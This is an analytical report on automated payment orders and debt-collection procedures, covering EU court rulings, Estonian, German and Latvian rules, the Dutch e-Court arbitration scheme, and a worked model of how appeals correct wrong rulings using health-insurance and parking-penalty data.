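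Kalamees, Sein and Saare (2025) review the main cases in *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs*, a University of Tartu study for the justice ministry. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), national law did not let a Spanish court assess a possibly unfair late-interest clause in a loan contract unless the borrower objected. The Court of Justice held that this breached the directive on unfair contract terms, because a business could deprive consumers of their protection simply by applying for a payment order instead of suing.

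The ruling covered only courts that already had the facts they needed. An Estonian court receives no contract, so it has nothing to assess. On a narrow reading, a country could comply with the ruling by keeping documents from its judges.

*Finanmadrid* (2016) made that reading harder to defend. When a borrower and three guarantors did not answer a claim over a 30,000-euro loan, a court secretary, who was not a judge, closed the case with an enforceable decision. The lender then asked a judge to enforce it, but the judge could not examine the contract either. The Court held that if the person handling the application has no power to check for unfair terms, the judge handling enforcement must have it.

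In *Profi Credit Polska* (2018), the lender relied on a promissory note that the borrower had signed blank and the lender had filled in later. The Polish court could examine the loan terms only if the borrower objected, so the outcome depended on how hard it was to object. Borrowers had two weeks to do so, and had to give reasons, facts and evidence and pay three-quarters of the court fee. The Court of Justice saw a significant risk that consumers would not object and ruled against the Polish rules. A week later, in *EOS Slovensko*, it reached a similar conclusion about Slovakia, where debtors had 15 days and had to give reasons.

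In late 2019 the Court ruled twice on the missing documents. In a second case involving Profi Credit Polska, it held that a judge who has serious doubts about a contract before giving a default judgment must be able to demand the documents and set aside national rules that prevent this. In *Bondora*, where a lender registered in Estonia had pursued borrowers in Spain, it held that courts may also demand the contract in the European payment order procedure for cross-border debts.

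Later cases established that a court cannot skip the check because it has too much work. They also require a court that finds no unfair terms to briefly say why, and to warn the consumer that they cannot raise the issue later if they miss the deadline. The duty to give reasons is a problem for automated orders, because an order that software assembles from the creditor's statement cannot truthfully contain them.

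### Does Estonia's objection pass the test?

Estonian debtors can object without giving reasons, which is an advantage over the Polish and Slovak rules. Kalamees and colleagues still conclude that the Estonian rules probably fall short. The 15-day deadline for objecting is as short as Slovakia's, and many consumers are passive or don't know what happens if they fail to object. The official form also has a box headed "Reasons for the objection", although the law requires none, so an ordinary reader may think they have to write a legal argument within 15 days.

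If objecting is too hard for the debtor, EU law requires a check when the court makes the order or when the creditor enforces it. Estonia has neither check, and its bailiffs may not question the debt behind an order. New evidence can normally justify reopening a judgment, but Estonian courts and legal writers reject this for payment orders because the procedure never examines evidence.

The study proposes that courts treat every consumer claim as legally difficult. Existing law already requires assistant judges to pass such cases to a judge, who could then demand the contract. This would meet the Court's requirements, but it would remove much of the savings from payment orders. If a judge spent half an hour on each of the 33,000 or so consumer credit claims in 2023, the work would take about 16,500 hours, the full working time of some ten judges. The study's alternative is to make objecting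 much easier, with a clearer form and a significantly longer deadline, though the Court has never said how long the deadline must be.

A duty to check claims can also weaken in practice, as it has in Spain. Since a 2015 reform, creditors there must supply documents, and court secretaries pass consumer claims to a judge. Sergio Cámara Lapuente, a Spanish professor of consumer law, told the Tartu researchers that judges checked very actively at first but have done so less in recent years under a mass of new claims. The courts' workload is the main argument for automating the orders, but it is also a reason to doubt that the human check would last.

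### The two Estonian cases in Luxembourg

Estonia's Supreme Court has now asked the Court of Justice directly about lending checks. The Court had already ruled in *OPR-Finance* (2020) that national courts must check, even if no one asks, whether a lender assessed the borrower's ability to pay, but that case was an ordinary lawsuit. EU Law Radar's *Case C-572/26, Kangi* quotes the official notice and sets out the new questions. Kangi is an invented name, used to protect the parties.

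The first question is whether EU law forbids a payment order procedure in which the court cannot check the lending decision and nobody checks it at enforcement either. The second is whether the borrower's right to object makes up for this. The Supreme Court asks the judges to consider that an objection needs no reasons and brings the case before a court that can check the decision. But it also points out that the papers contain nothing about whether the lender assessed the borrower, that he may fail to object out of ignorance, and that he risks much higher costs if he objects and loses.

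According to the commentary in EU Law Radar, the objection will probably fail this test. In *OPR-Finance* the Court also rejected a Czech rule that penalised the lender only if the borrower complained within a three-year limitation period, so a two-week period looks even harder to defend. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because the Czech borrower had to raise the lender's failure himself, whereas an Estonian borrower only has to say that he disagrees, and the court then looks for the failure. But a borrower who knows he took the money and did not repay it has no obvious reason to disagree.

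If the debtor's right to object is not enough, the third question is whether Estonian courts must stop accepting consumer credit claims in this procedure altogether. If so, the judges' temporary halt of 2025 would become a legal obligation.

The companion case concerns the same debt in insolvency. EU Law Radar's *Case C-571/26, Kahmus* explains that Estonian law treats a claim in a consumer's insolvency as uncontested if it rests on a final court decision, even when that decision doesn't show whether any court examined the loan. The Supreme Court asks whether the insolvency court must examine the loan itself and reduce the debt if the lender broke the rules. Tarvis reports that Estonian courts already refuse to accept such claims automatically, and questions whether the statute allows this. EU Law Radar lists both cases as pending.

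### German and Latvian versions

Other countries divide the work between software, staff and debtors differently.

| Country | What the court checks before making an order | Time to object | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Formal conditions, late interest and the cost of loans | 15 days, or 30 abroad | None |
| Germany | Formal conditions and the cost of loans | 14 days, then 14 more after the enforceable order | None for the first objection |
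| Latvia | Mainly the debtor's identity, status and address | 30 days | None, but proof if the debtor says she has paid |
| Spain | Documents, with a judge looking for unfair terms | 20 days | Brief |

Germany's procedure is the *Mahnverfahren*, and software handles most cases. Applications from each federal state generally go to one court, such as the one in Stuttgart for Baden-Württemberg. There is no upper limit on the claim. The court checks the form of the application but not whether the debt exists. It then sends the debtor a notice, and she has 14 days to object.

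If she does nothing, the creditor has to apply again, this time for an enforceable order. That order has the same force as a default judgment, and she has another 14 days to challenge it in writing and bring the case before an ordinary court. A debtor who missed the first deadline by two days would therefore get a second letter and another chance to object, which would have helped the woman in Finland. Even so, some German lawyers consider the two-week deadline too short under EU law.

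Germany also keeps expensive loans out of the procedure. A lender cannot use it if the yearly cost of the loan was more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate at signing. For a contract signed just after 1 July 2025, when the base rate was 1.27 per cent, the limit was 13.27 per cent. Many of the loans that caused the trouble in Estonia would probably exceed this limit. A rule-based system can apply the test instantly, but the test would not exclude a cheap loan to someone who could not afford it.

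Latvia has gone furthest in removing people from the process. In October 2025 its justice ministry wrote to its Estonian counterpart that Latvia planned payment orders that "would not be made by a judge or any other person", and that mistakes in them might cause complications (Rieksta-Liepiņa, 2025, *Urgent*). The ministry asked whether Estonia had ever generated an erroneous order and how a debtor could appeal against one. By then the Estonian courts had halted consumer credit claims for five months.

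Latvia's parliament adopted the change on 21 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to the Saeima's *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), courts can now decide these cases without a judge's individual assessment for debts of up to 15,000 euros. In return, the law gives debtors 30 days to object instead of 14, and lets the court correct errors in automated decisions on its own initiative or at a party's request. The ministry defends the change by saying that automation applies only if there is no dispute or the debtor has had the chance to raise one. Like the Estonian procedure, this treats an unanswered letter as agreement. If the Court of Justice decides that the right to object cannot replace a check of the lending decision, Latvia's longer deadline may not be enough for consumer loans.

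According to the Latvian Court Administration's *Par automatizācijas procesu saistību piespiedu izpildīšanu brīdinājuma kārtībā*, the new system looks up the debtor's address from her name and personal code, and rejects the application if she has died or has no registered address. Once she replies or the deadline passes, the system generates the decision and adds an electronic seal in place of a judge's signature. The Court Administration's *Pieteikums par saistību piespiedu izpildīšanu brīdinājuma kārtībā izmaiņas Iepriekš un tagad* shows that creditors also have a simpler application form, which drops boxes where they used to explain their claim in their own words and no longer requires them to attach a document.

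The debtor can admit the whole debt, admit part of it, reject it, or say that she has already paid. She can reply online, by email, by post or in person. If she says she has already paid, she needs a document to prove it. A customer who paid the plumber in cash and kept no receipt is therefore better off rejecting the debt, which requires no proof.

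## The Dutch e-Court and automated arbitration of consumer debts

Several years before Latvia took judges out of its payment orders, a Dutch organisation called e-Court was producing rulings on unpaid bills largely by computer. As a private arbitration body, it needed the agreement of both sides, which it got from the small print. By January 2018, 94 per cent of Dutch health insurers and the online shop Bol.com had a clause in their standard terms that let them take unpaid bills to e-Court. Within months e-Court had stopped work. Netjes and Lodder (2019), in *e-Court*, describe its procedure in detail and defend it.

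### From the policy terms to the bailiff

Suppose a woman falls 300 euros behind with her health insurance, and her insurer's terms contain e-Court's model clause. If the insurer takes the dispute to e-Court, she has one month to choose a state court instead, because Dutch law accepts arbitration clauses in standard terms for consumers only if they allow that month.

GGN, a bailiffs' organisation that collects debts, sends her a letter that opens with the words "call for arbitration" and gives the date the case will start. She reads under the fifth point that she can choose the district court by writing to GGN within a month. She also reads that she can avoid e-Court's fee by paying within two weeks, and that a state court would cost more. If she does nothing for a month, she gives up her right to go to a state court.

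e-Court then emails the debtor a login for the online case, and the first round runs from 9:00 on a Monday to 17:00 that Friday. She can upload documents during those five days and has three days to object to the arbitrator e-Court has appointed. She can ask for a hearing, but according to van Gelder, in *Online Dispute Resolution*, the 2017 rules provided for one only if the arbitrator wanted it or both sides asked in writing. If she answers the claim, the two sides can respond to each other in a second week, and a human arbitrator then decides.

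If the debtor has not answered by Friday at 17:00, the insurer wins unless the claim looks clearly unlawful or unfounded. Software handled these cases in seven steps. It identified the parties, established that e-Court could hear the case, checked that its procedural rules were applied correctly, chose a template, chose the outcome, produced the digitally signed award, and checked that the claim was not unjust or unlawful. It was a simple rule-based system, although newspapers called it a robot judge. It screened for bad claims by looking for unusual ones, such as very old or very large claims, or many tiny ones that suggested someone was running up costs.

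Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be human. e-Court therefore issued the software's awards in the name of an arbitrator, who made only random checks. A person also reviewed each company's standard terms at the outset, and the software relied on that review for the claims that followed.

Before the insurer could send a bailiff to collect, it needed enforcement permission from a court, which allowed the arbitrator's award to be enforced as if it were a judgment. The arbitrator applied for this on the insurer's behalf, usually at the district court in Almelo. A judge examined the award briefly and could refuse only on limited grounds, for example if there was no valid arbitration agreement, the award gave no reasons, or the debtor had had no chance to be heard. The debtor did not have to request this check, so it was the only point at which a state judge would look at the case of someone who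 had stayed silent.

### What each side paid

Van Gelder compares e-Court's fee with what a company paid in the state courts in 2018. The table adds the 124 euros that a court charged for permission to enforce an e-Court ruling, which a state court judgment does not need.

| Company's claim | State court | e-Court (before VAT) with enforcement permission |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 euros | 119 euros | 85 + 124 = 209 euros |
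| 500 to 5,000 euros | 476 euros | 85 + 124 = 209 euros |

On a debt of 300 euros, the state court was therefore 90 euros cheaper for the insurer, and probably no slower. e-Court promised a ruling within eight weeks, while the state courts took six weeks on average for small civil cases in 2017. Van Gelder suggests that the compulsory month explains the difference.

For larger debts the saving was obvious, but for small ones e-Court must have offered something else, most likely bundling. It repeatedly tried to combine all of one creditor's cases so as to pay the 124-euro charge for permission only once, which for a hundred debtors would have come to 1.24 euros each. A court ruled in 2013 that every award needed its own permission. e-Court would not tell Netjes and Lodder how it could cover the 124-euro charge from a fee of 85 euros, saying this was confidential. They conclude that the insurers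 made up the difference and probably paid more.

The debtor's costs also rose before any ruling. According to *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk* (2018), a record of written questions and answers in the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer), bailiffs charged 133 euros for the summons, which added 44 per cent to a 300-euro debt. The minister for legal protection, Sander Dekker, replied that bailiffs had no right to pass this cost on to the debtor, because no law gave them the task of summoning people to arbitration.

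The members of parliament also cited press reports that debtors owed the 133 euros after two weeks, when they still had two weeks to choose a state court, and that GGN sometimes started the case after three weeks. Dekker said this would breach the clause. e-Court told him that its software prevented cases from starting early, and he did not establish who was right.

### How many debtors reached a person

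Netjes and Lodder put e-Court's caseload at 20,000 claims in 2017 and report that it expected to handle more than 40,000 in 2018. These figures are uncertain. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Groothuizen en Pia Dijkstra* (2018), Dekker says that e-Court refused to give him its numbers because they were commercially sensitive. The insurers that used it told him that they had each supplied between 6,500 and more than 20,000 cases in 2017, so the smallest and largest suppliers alone would account for over 26,500. Some of those debtors settled before an award, which may explain why this total exceeds Netjes and Lodder's figure.

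Only 12 per cent of defendants answered the claim. Out of 20,000 claims, an arbitrator would have read about 2,400 defences, and software would have handled the other 17,600, except those picked for random checks.

Hardly anyone used the right to choose a state court. *The robot judge of e-Court* (de Ruiter, 2018) reports that Tim Staal, one of the journalists who investigated e-Court, told a debate at the University of Amsterdam that only six people had ever done so. Netjes and Lodder mention 33,000 procedures in all. If the two counts cover the same period, one debtor in 5,500 chose a state court, whereas in Estonia roughly a fifth to a third of debtors object to a payment order.

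The comparison is a little unfair to e-Court. An Estonian debtor has to object to get any hearing, but a Dutch debtor with a good defence could answer the claim online and have a human arbitrator decide it. Choosing the state court changed who ruled and could raise the costs. Even so, six is very few, and the father of one debtor, Dennis, told journalists he had not understood from the letter that they could still opt out of e-Court.

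### The virtual court of 2010

e-Court did not begin as a debt collection system. It opened in 2009 or 2010 (accounts differ) as a general online court for civil disputes of up to 100,000 euros. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reported a fee of 375 euros, a guaranteed ruling within eight weeks and a further month for an appeal. The founder, Henriëtte Nakad, a former lawyer at the firm NautaDutilh, had twenty freelance judges who could handle 1,000 cases a month. She hoped to employ hundreds of judges within five years. Anyone unhappy with the ruling could appeal, and the plan relied on people throughout.

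The first difficulty was enforcement. e-Court initially offered a form of ruling that has only the force of a contract under Dutch law, so it had a notary record the result in a deed that a bailiff could enforce. *Geschillen als handelswaar* (Bauw, 2018), a critical essay by a law professor in Utrecht, explains why this failed. A notary must make sure that people know what they are agreeing to and agree freely, and the government concluded in 2011 that a reference in standard terms did not show this. The professional bodies for notaries and bailiffs then forbade their members to take part.

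The government also objected to words such as "court", "judges" and "judgment" on e-Court's website. e-Court promised to change them, but Bauw thinks it never did so wholeheartedly. In August 2013 the state secretary, Fred Teeven, wrote to remind e-Court of what it had agreed. Teeven had belonged to e-Court's committee of recommendation for nine months in 2010, before he joined the government. Members of parliament later asked whether he should have handled the matter.

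After the deeds failed, e-Court moved to arbitration, and from 2014 it took only debt collection cases. Two early rulings by the court in Almelo show how weak the debtors' consent could be. In 2011 the court refused to enforce an award because neither the contract nor the standard terms had mentioned arbitration. It said that doing nothing is not the same as accepting. In 2012 it allowed enforcement in a case where the company had added the arbitration clause to its terms after the customer signed, because the company had told him about the new terms and he had not opposed them. The insurers later informed their own customers of the change in the same way.

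### Praise in September, criticism in January

In September 2017 Frits Bakker, who chaired the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, predicted at an annual event for judges that courts would be able to handle most lawsuits automatically. He said a robot judge could work fast, efficiently and cheaply.

Four months later he attacked e-Court as a black box and a robot judge, and said that it was not impartial and unlawfully denied people a state court. Netjes and Lodder treat this as a change of mind, but it needn't be one, because a person can want software in public courts, under public control, and still object to a private company using it on its customers' debts. His complaint that e-Court was a robot judge, however, is hard to reconcile with his September speech.

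The television programme Nieuwsuur covered the findings of the investigative platform Investico on 17 January 2018, and Investico published them in the magazine De Groene Amsterdammer the next day. Investico wrote that the justice system was being privatised rapidly and through the back door, according to a passage quoted on Straetus's company blog. Straetus sums up the findings as a production line of rulings with no outside scrutiny. An arbitrator named Blokland reportedly said that he did not check whether documents were correct, never spoke to the parties and signed rulings without looking at them. If so, some awards did not receive even the random checks that Netjes and Lodder mention.

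The other publication was *Rechtspraak op bestelling?!* ("Justice to order?!") by André Moerman and Bart Houkes, social advisers who give free help with debts, benefits and housing. They accused e-Court of deliberately misleading debtors about their right to a state court. Moerman said that social advisers' clients were often unable to conduct a case online. Moerman and Houkes also claimed that e-Court could get court approval for its awards without any real check under consumer law.

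Dekker answered parliament's questions on 18 April. He liked the idea of quick, cheap online dispute resolution but worried about decisions made without a judge. He confirmed that judges checked e-Court's awards in different ways, because each could depart from the judiciary's recommendation on how to do it, and he thought these differences undesirable. He did not say whether the Almelo court had been too quick. Bauw notes with some amusement that e-Court reported the minister's views that week under a headline about his appreciation for it.

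### Questions that never reached the Supreme Court

After the publicity, judges stopped granting enforcement permission, and without it e-Court's awards were of little use to an insurer whose customer would not pay. In April 2018 the lower courts agreed that, to settle the law, they would put preliminary questions to the Supreme Court when e-Court next applied for permission. The Supreme Court can answer such questions while a case is still running. Netjes and Lodder expected them to cover automated default rulings, arbitration clauses in consumer contracts, the reasons an award must include, and how closely a court must check the award.

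The courts could put questions about e-Court to the Supreme Court only if an application was pending. According to Bauw, e-Court withdrew all its applications once it learned of this plan. By November 2018 the Supreme Court had received no questions, and e-Court had been idle since the withdrawal. Netjes and Lodder still described it as out of operation in 2019, with the decision pending, and neither they nor Bauw mention any lawsuit over the halt. There is no sign that the Supreme Court ever ruled on the scheme, and it is unclear whether any litigation followed.

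e-Court had a reason for avoiding the Dutch courts. It argued that judges had a financial interest in the outcome, because e-Court was taking away cases that earned them fees. Matthijs Kaaks, a lawyer, estimated that the courts made 200 million euros a year from some 400,000 undisputed debt cases, which cost them 12 euros each to process and brought in between 119 and 476 euros. The estimate is too high on its own figures, since even if every creditor paid 476 euros the surplus would be about 186 million. But a profit of at least 107 euros on a routine judgment is still a real interest.

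Netjes and Lodder wanted the EU's Court of Justice to answer the questions instead. But only a national court or tribunal can refer questions to that court, so when e-Court withdrew its applications, it also removed the most obvious way for the questions to get there.

The insurers then had to find another way to collect. One of them, CZ, said in February 2018 that it was looking for a replacement that would be equally cheap and easy to use. The state courts could not offer one quickly. In April their project for exchanging documents electronically failed after costing 220 million euros, against an original budget of 7 million.

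### The 2019 defence

Netjes and Lodder at first largely agreed with the social advisers. But after comparing the procedure with the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights, they concluded that e-Court had respected that right and that most of the criticism was political or protectionist.

The strongest argument from e-Court's defenders is a comparison with the state courts. When a debtor does not appear in a state court, staff check the claim only lightly and a judge signs the ruling. A state court may also give the debtor only a week's notice of the hearing, whereas e-Court gave a month's notice and then five days to respond. GGN found that debtors contacted it sooner in e-Court cases and made three times as many payment arrangements. GGN earned money from these cases, but the claim is plausible, since many debtors need an instalment plan more than a ruling.

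They are less convincing on consent. They accept that a clause used by 94 per cent of insurers, for insurance that everyone must buy, would probably not count as voluntary on its own, but they think the month to choose a state court cures this. Yet they write that silence is too weak a basis for giving up such an important right, and that e-Court should obtain explicit consent if it reopens. Since 88 per cent of defendants never responded, their objection to relying on silence seems to apply to most of e-Court's awards.

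On independence, Bauw points out that an arbitrator who rejected too many claims could endanger e-Court's commercial relationship with the company that supplied them. Netjes and Lodder accepted e-Court's statement that it had no contracts with these companies and received no referral payments from them. This is hard to reconcile with their own conclusion that insurers covered the difference between the 85-euro fee and the 124-euro court charge. Somebody must have arranged that, and only e-Court's accounts could show the terms.

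The defence of e-Court on transparency is legally sound. Arbitration is usually confidential, no rule required e-Court to publish awards or arbitrators' names, and it began to publish some in early 2018. Bauw replies that confidentiality suits businesses, which generally choose their own arbitrators and protect their own interests. A consumer who owes 300 euros in premiums does neither, so outsiders need to be able to check how e-Court treats them.

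The evidence on accuracy is the weakest. Netjes and Lodder write that nobody had ever proved one of e-Court's calculations wrong, but they cite an article co-written by e-Court's founder. Correct calculations also don't show that the debtor owed the money. *The Rise of the Robotic Judge in Modern Court Proceedings* (Nakad-Weststrate, van den Herik and colleagues, 2015) also uses e-Court's data to argue that software improves legal decisions. Only five people in 33,000 procedures complained that they did not understand the process, but people who don't understand a process rarely complain to the company running it.

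They also argue that a bailiff has a legal duty to check a claim before summoning anyone. But the minister had found that an e-Court summons was not one of a bailiff's official tasks, so it is doubtful that the duty applied. The software's search for unusual claims would not have replaced the bailiff's check. If the woman in Utrecht had paid her 300 euros and the insurer had credited the money to another customer, the claim would have looked normal.

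### What the software was to blame for

Critics at the time tended to attack all of e-Court's problems together. *E-Court en 'robotrechtspraak'* (van Duin, 2018), for example, did so under a subtitle about efficiency at the expense of legal protection. Two thought experiments help separate the problems. In one, an arbitrator reads every file but e-Court otherwise stays the same. In the other, a state court takes over the same software.

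| Complaint | An arbitrator reads every file | A state court uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Consent comes from small print | Remains | Disappears, because a court needs no consent |
| Only creditors can bring cases | Remains | Disappears |
| The decision-maker depends on companies for its work | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Awards and arbitrators' names stay private | Remains | Mostly disappears |
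| Judges check awards unevenly before enforcement | Remains | Disappears, because a judgment needs no permission |
| Nobody reads the case of a silent debtor | Disappears | Remains |
| Silence counts as agreement | Remains | Remains |

Most of the complaints were about private arbitration of mass debts. For example, only creditors could start a case, and no change to the software would have altered that. An insurer could pursue a customer at e-Court for unpaid premiums, but a customer whose insurer had refused to cover a medical bill would have had to go to the state court or to a separate complaints body for health insurance.

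The last complaint would still hold in both cases, and it also applies to payment orders, the public counterpart of e-Court's procedure. Dutch state courts treated silence in much the same way when they gave default judgments.

The remaining fault, that nobody read some of the cases, came from the automation itself. Rough figures suggest it was avoidable. Spending a quarter of an hour on each of the 17,600 silent debtors' files would have taken 4,400 hours, or about three full-time arbitrators. At 100 euros an hour, this would have cost 25 euros a case, well within the 85-euro fee. Unless the fee was already paying for something else, e-Court's business may have depended less on removing people than Blokland's remarks suggested.

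An arbitrator who read the file would still have approved a claim for 300 euros if the file contained only the insurer's account. In cases about unpaid premiums, the useful document is the customer's payment history, which the insurer already has and could attach automatically. Software could then compare the payments with the claim and pass any mismatch to a person, even if the customer never opened the letter.

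At the Amsterdam debate, Evert Verhulp, a law professor, suggested another use for such software. Both sides would enter their information, and the system would show a judge where they disagreed. The parties could also learn early how strong their cases were. This is close to what British Columbia's tribunal does before a member rules, and it requires no arbitration clause. But it works only when the debtor takes part, and seven in eight of e-Court's debtors did not.

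## How many wrong rulings an appeal right corrects

Estonian debtors object to payment orders far more often than e-Court's debtors chose a state court, but neither rate measures how many wrong rulings survive. A wrong ruling is corrected only if the loser learns of it in time, appeals, and gets a reviewer who sees the mistake, so many errors can survive even if each step is likely.

### From 800 mistakes to 45 corrections

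Let *e* be the share of first rulings that are wrong. Let *n* be the chance that the loser learns of the ruling in time to appeal, *a* the chance that a wronged loser who knows of the ruling appeals, and *r* the chance that the review corrects the ruling. Appeals then correct a share *n* × *a* × *r* of the wrong rulings, and the share of all rulings that stay wrong is *e*(1 − *n* × *a* × *r*).

In a hypothetical example, software gives 10,000 rulings and 8 per cent, or 800, are wrong. If *n* is 0.7, 560 of the people who wrongly lost hear in time to appeal. If *a* is 0.1, 56 of them appeal, and if *r* is 0.8, about 45 win. The appeals correct 5.6 per cent of the wrong rulings and lower the error rate from 8 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

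Because the terms multiply, the smallest one, the appeal rate, reduces corrections the most. With perfect delivery and perfect reviewers, corrections would rise only from 45 to 80, since nine in ten of the wronged would still not appeal. If instead every wronged loser who knew of the ruling appealed, there would be 448 corrections.

### Why the reversal rate reveals so little

A court running such a scheme would not know about the 800 mistakes. It would see only the appeals. Suppose that another 92 people appeal against correct rulings, and that reviewers dismiss all of these appeals. The court then counts 148 appeals and 45 reversals, a reversal rate of about 30 per cent. Critics could cite this as proof that the software is often wrong, and supporters as proof that most complaints are baseless. A second invented court, whose software makes a quarter as many mistakes, could publish exactly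 the same figures:

| Out of 10,000 rulings | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings | 800 | 200 |
| Wronged losers who learn of the ruling in time | 560 | 140 |
| Those who appeal | 56 (10%) | 56 (40%) |
| Appeals against correct rulings | 92 | 92 |
| Reversals | 45 | 45 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong rulings left standing | 755 | 155 |

Only the first three rows and the last differ, and a court cannot fill them in from its own appeal records.

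### Saving time and correcting errors

The design saves judges' time only if few people appeal, but most of those who are wronged must appeal for it to protect people. In court A, judges hear 148 of 10,000 cases and leave 755 mistakes uncorrected. To correct half the mistakes, with *n* and *r* unchanged, about 89 per cent of the wronged losers who know of the ruling would have to appeal, which means 500 appeals.

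Judges could easily manage 500 appeals if nobody else appealed. But in court A, 1.4 per cent of the informed losers whose rulings were correct also appealed. If their rate rose in the same proportion, there would be about 1,320 appeals in all, and the reversal rate would still be 30 per cent. If an easier procedure raised the appeal rate among all informed losers to the same 89 per cent, judges would have to hear about 6,250 cases. A scheme can therefore protect wronged losers without taking much of judges' time only if those losers are few and much more likely to appeal than the rest.

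Ordinary courts also hold fewer hearings than this comparison suggests. England and Wales had 1,938,000 county court claims and 54,000 trials in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice, or about 280 trials for every 10,000 claims. Some of those trials concern earlier claims, and judges do much work outside trials. Even so, holding a hearing for each of 1,320 appeals would mean more than four times as many hearings as those courts now hold. The 148 appeals in court A would cut today's hearings by about half but leave almost every mistake in place. Many claims now end without a trial because the parties settle, and a quick machine ruling might discourage settlement.

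### What silence in the county court can mean

In 2025 the English courts gave 1,118,000 default judgments, four for every one of the 279,000 claims that defendants contested. We cannot work out *n* or *a* from this ratio, because nobody knows how many of the defendants who did not respond owed the money.

The ratio does suggest that few people would appeal machine rulings at first. Someone who did not answer the claim would receive the ruling the same way, probably at the same address, and would have to respond to something that looks final.

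Lawyers also affect *a*. In defended claims from October to December 2025, only the claimant had a lawyer in 41 per cent of cases, and only the defendant in 3 per cent. This imbalance could tilt the results even if the software were impartial. Suppose that half of the 800 hypothetical mistakes went against companies and half against individuals. If the companies always learned of a ruling and appealed 60 per cent of the time, reviewers would correct 192 of the mistakes against them. At the earlier rates, reviewers would correct only 22 of the mistakes against individuals. That would leave 208 mistakes against companies and 378 against individuals.

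### Refusals by American health insurers

The best figures on appeals against high-volume decisions come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run health plans for Americans on Medicare, the public programme mostly for older people. Doctors must ask the insurer to approve many treatments beforehand. Insurers answered nearly 53 million such requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million wholly or partly, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals appealed.

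So appeals undid about 380,000 refusals, or 9 per cent of the total. Some 3.6 million went unchallenged, and the share of errors that appeals corrected depends on how many of those were wrong. If one in twenty was wrong, appeals corrected about two-thirds of all wrong refusals. If one in five was, they corrected about a third. If the unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as the challenged ones, appeals corrected only one error in nine. These estimates are too generous because they count every reversal as a corrected error. As KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

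The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examines requests for admission to a nursing facility after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of these requests. Patients and doctors appealed against 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed their decision in 95 per cent of the appeals. The inspector general, a federal watchdog, concluded that insurers had at first refused some patients care they needed, and was concerned about the refusals that nobody had challenged. That concern is reasonable, since those refusals could nearly all be right only if almost every patient with a good case had appealed, which is hard to believe.

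Appeal success rates vary too much between insurers to be a simple measure of accuracy. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers reversed 43 per cent of the refusals of rehabilitation hospital care that patients appealed, with rates for individual insurers ranging from 14 to 86 per cent.

Older figures from the government-run part of Medicare show that the success rate of appeals depends on who chooses to appeal. In 2022, patients and suppliers appealed against 19.6 per cent of refusals for non-emergency ambulance journeys and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For medical equipment such as wheelchairs, they appealed against only 1.5 per cent of refusals but won 63.9 per cent of the appeals. The higher success rate suggests that more of the equipment refusals were mistaken, yet appeals overturned a far smaller share of them.

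| First decision | Losers who appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all these decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage nursing-facility refusals, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Government-run Medicare, ambulance refusals, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Government-run Medicare, equipment refusals, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
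| London traffic and parking penalties, 2024–25 | About 0.5% | 45% | About 0.2% |

The comparison with courts is limited partly because patients have a doctor who knows the file and often wants the treatment approved, whereas a borrower facing a lender usually has no one to help. It is also unclear how much of the first decision is made by software. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but the published counts do not separate refusals that software proposed from those that staff wrote.

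### English parking penalties

The last row of the table concerns penalties that English councils issue for parking, bus lane and moving traffic offences. A motorist first complains to the council and can then appeal to an independent adjudicator, who is a lawyer. The Independent put London's appeals at 0.45 per cent of penalties issued, though its own figures suggest a slightly higher share, so roughly one penalty in 200 reaches an adjudicator. London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 43,193 decided appeals in 2024–25, of which motorists won 19,625.

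The discount for early payment is an obvious explanation for the low rate. Councils halve the penalty for anyone who pays within 14 days, and Camden Council offers the discount again after it rejects an early informal challenge, but the offer has generally lapsed by the time a case reaches the tribunal. Motorists settled 68,125 of the 82,076 paid penalties in Bromley at the discounted rate, according to the council's *Annual parking services performance report 2024/25*. Appealing is free, but a motorist who appeals against a £100 penalty gives up the option of paying £50 and will owe either £100 or nothing. Appealing therefore saves money on average only if the chance of winning is above 50 per cent, and a motorist who is 40 per cent sure that the council made a mistake does better to pay. If the discount were only a quarter, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent, so more doubtful cases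 would reach the tribunal and the success rate would probably fall, even if councils issued penalties in the same way.

Motorists also win for reasons that have little to do with the adjudicator. Outside London, appeals go to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal, whose *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) shows 7,152 wins and 10,029 losses, a success rate of 42 per cent. In 4,831 of the wins, the council did not contest the appeal. Excluding these and the appeals that motorists withdrew, adjudicators found for the motorist in 19 per cent of cases. Some councils did not contest the appeal because the motorist had produced new evidence, such as proof of having sold the car.

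The success rate of appeals can change quickly depending on how willing a council is to contest them. In clean air zones, where drivers of polluting vehicles must pay a charge, the rate rose from 34 to 48 per cent in a year. Motorists won 470 more appeals than the year before, and the authorities had chosen not to contest 444 of those 470.

Enforcement by camera is spreading, but the appeal figures do not show whether it is more or less accurate than enforcement by street officers. Officers issue most parking penalties, and motorists won 40 per cent of parking appeals. Councils use cameras for moving traffic offences such as banned turns, and motorists won 34 per cent of those appeals. The gap may have causes other than accuracy, because motorists choose whether to appeal and the appeal rates for the two kinds of penalty are unknown.

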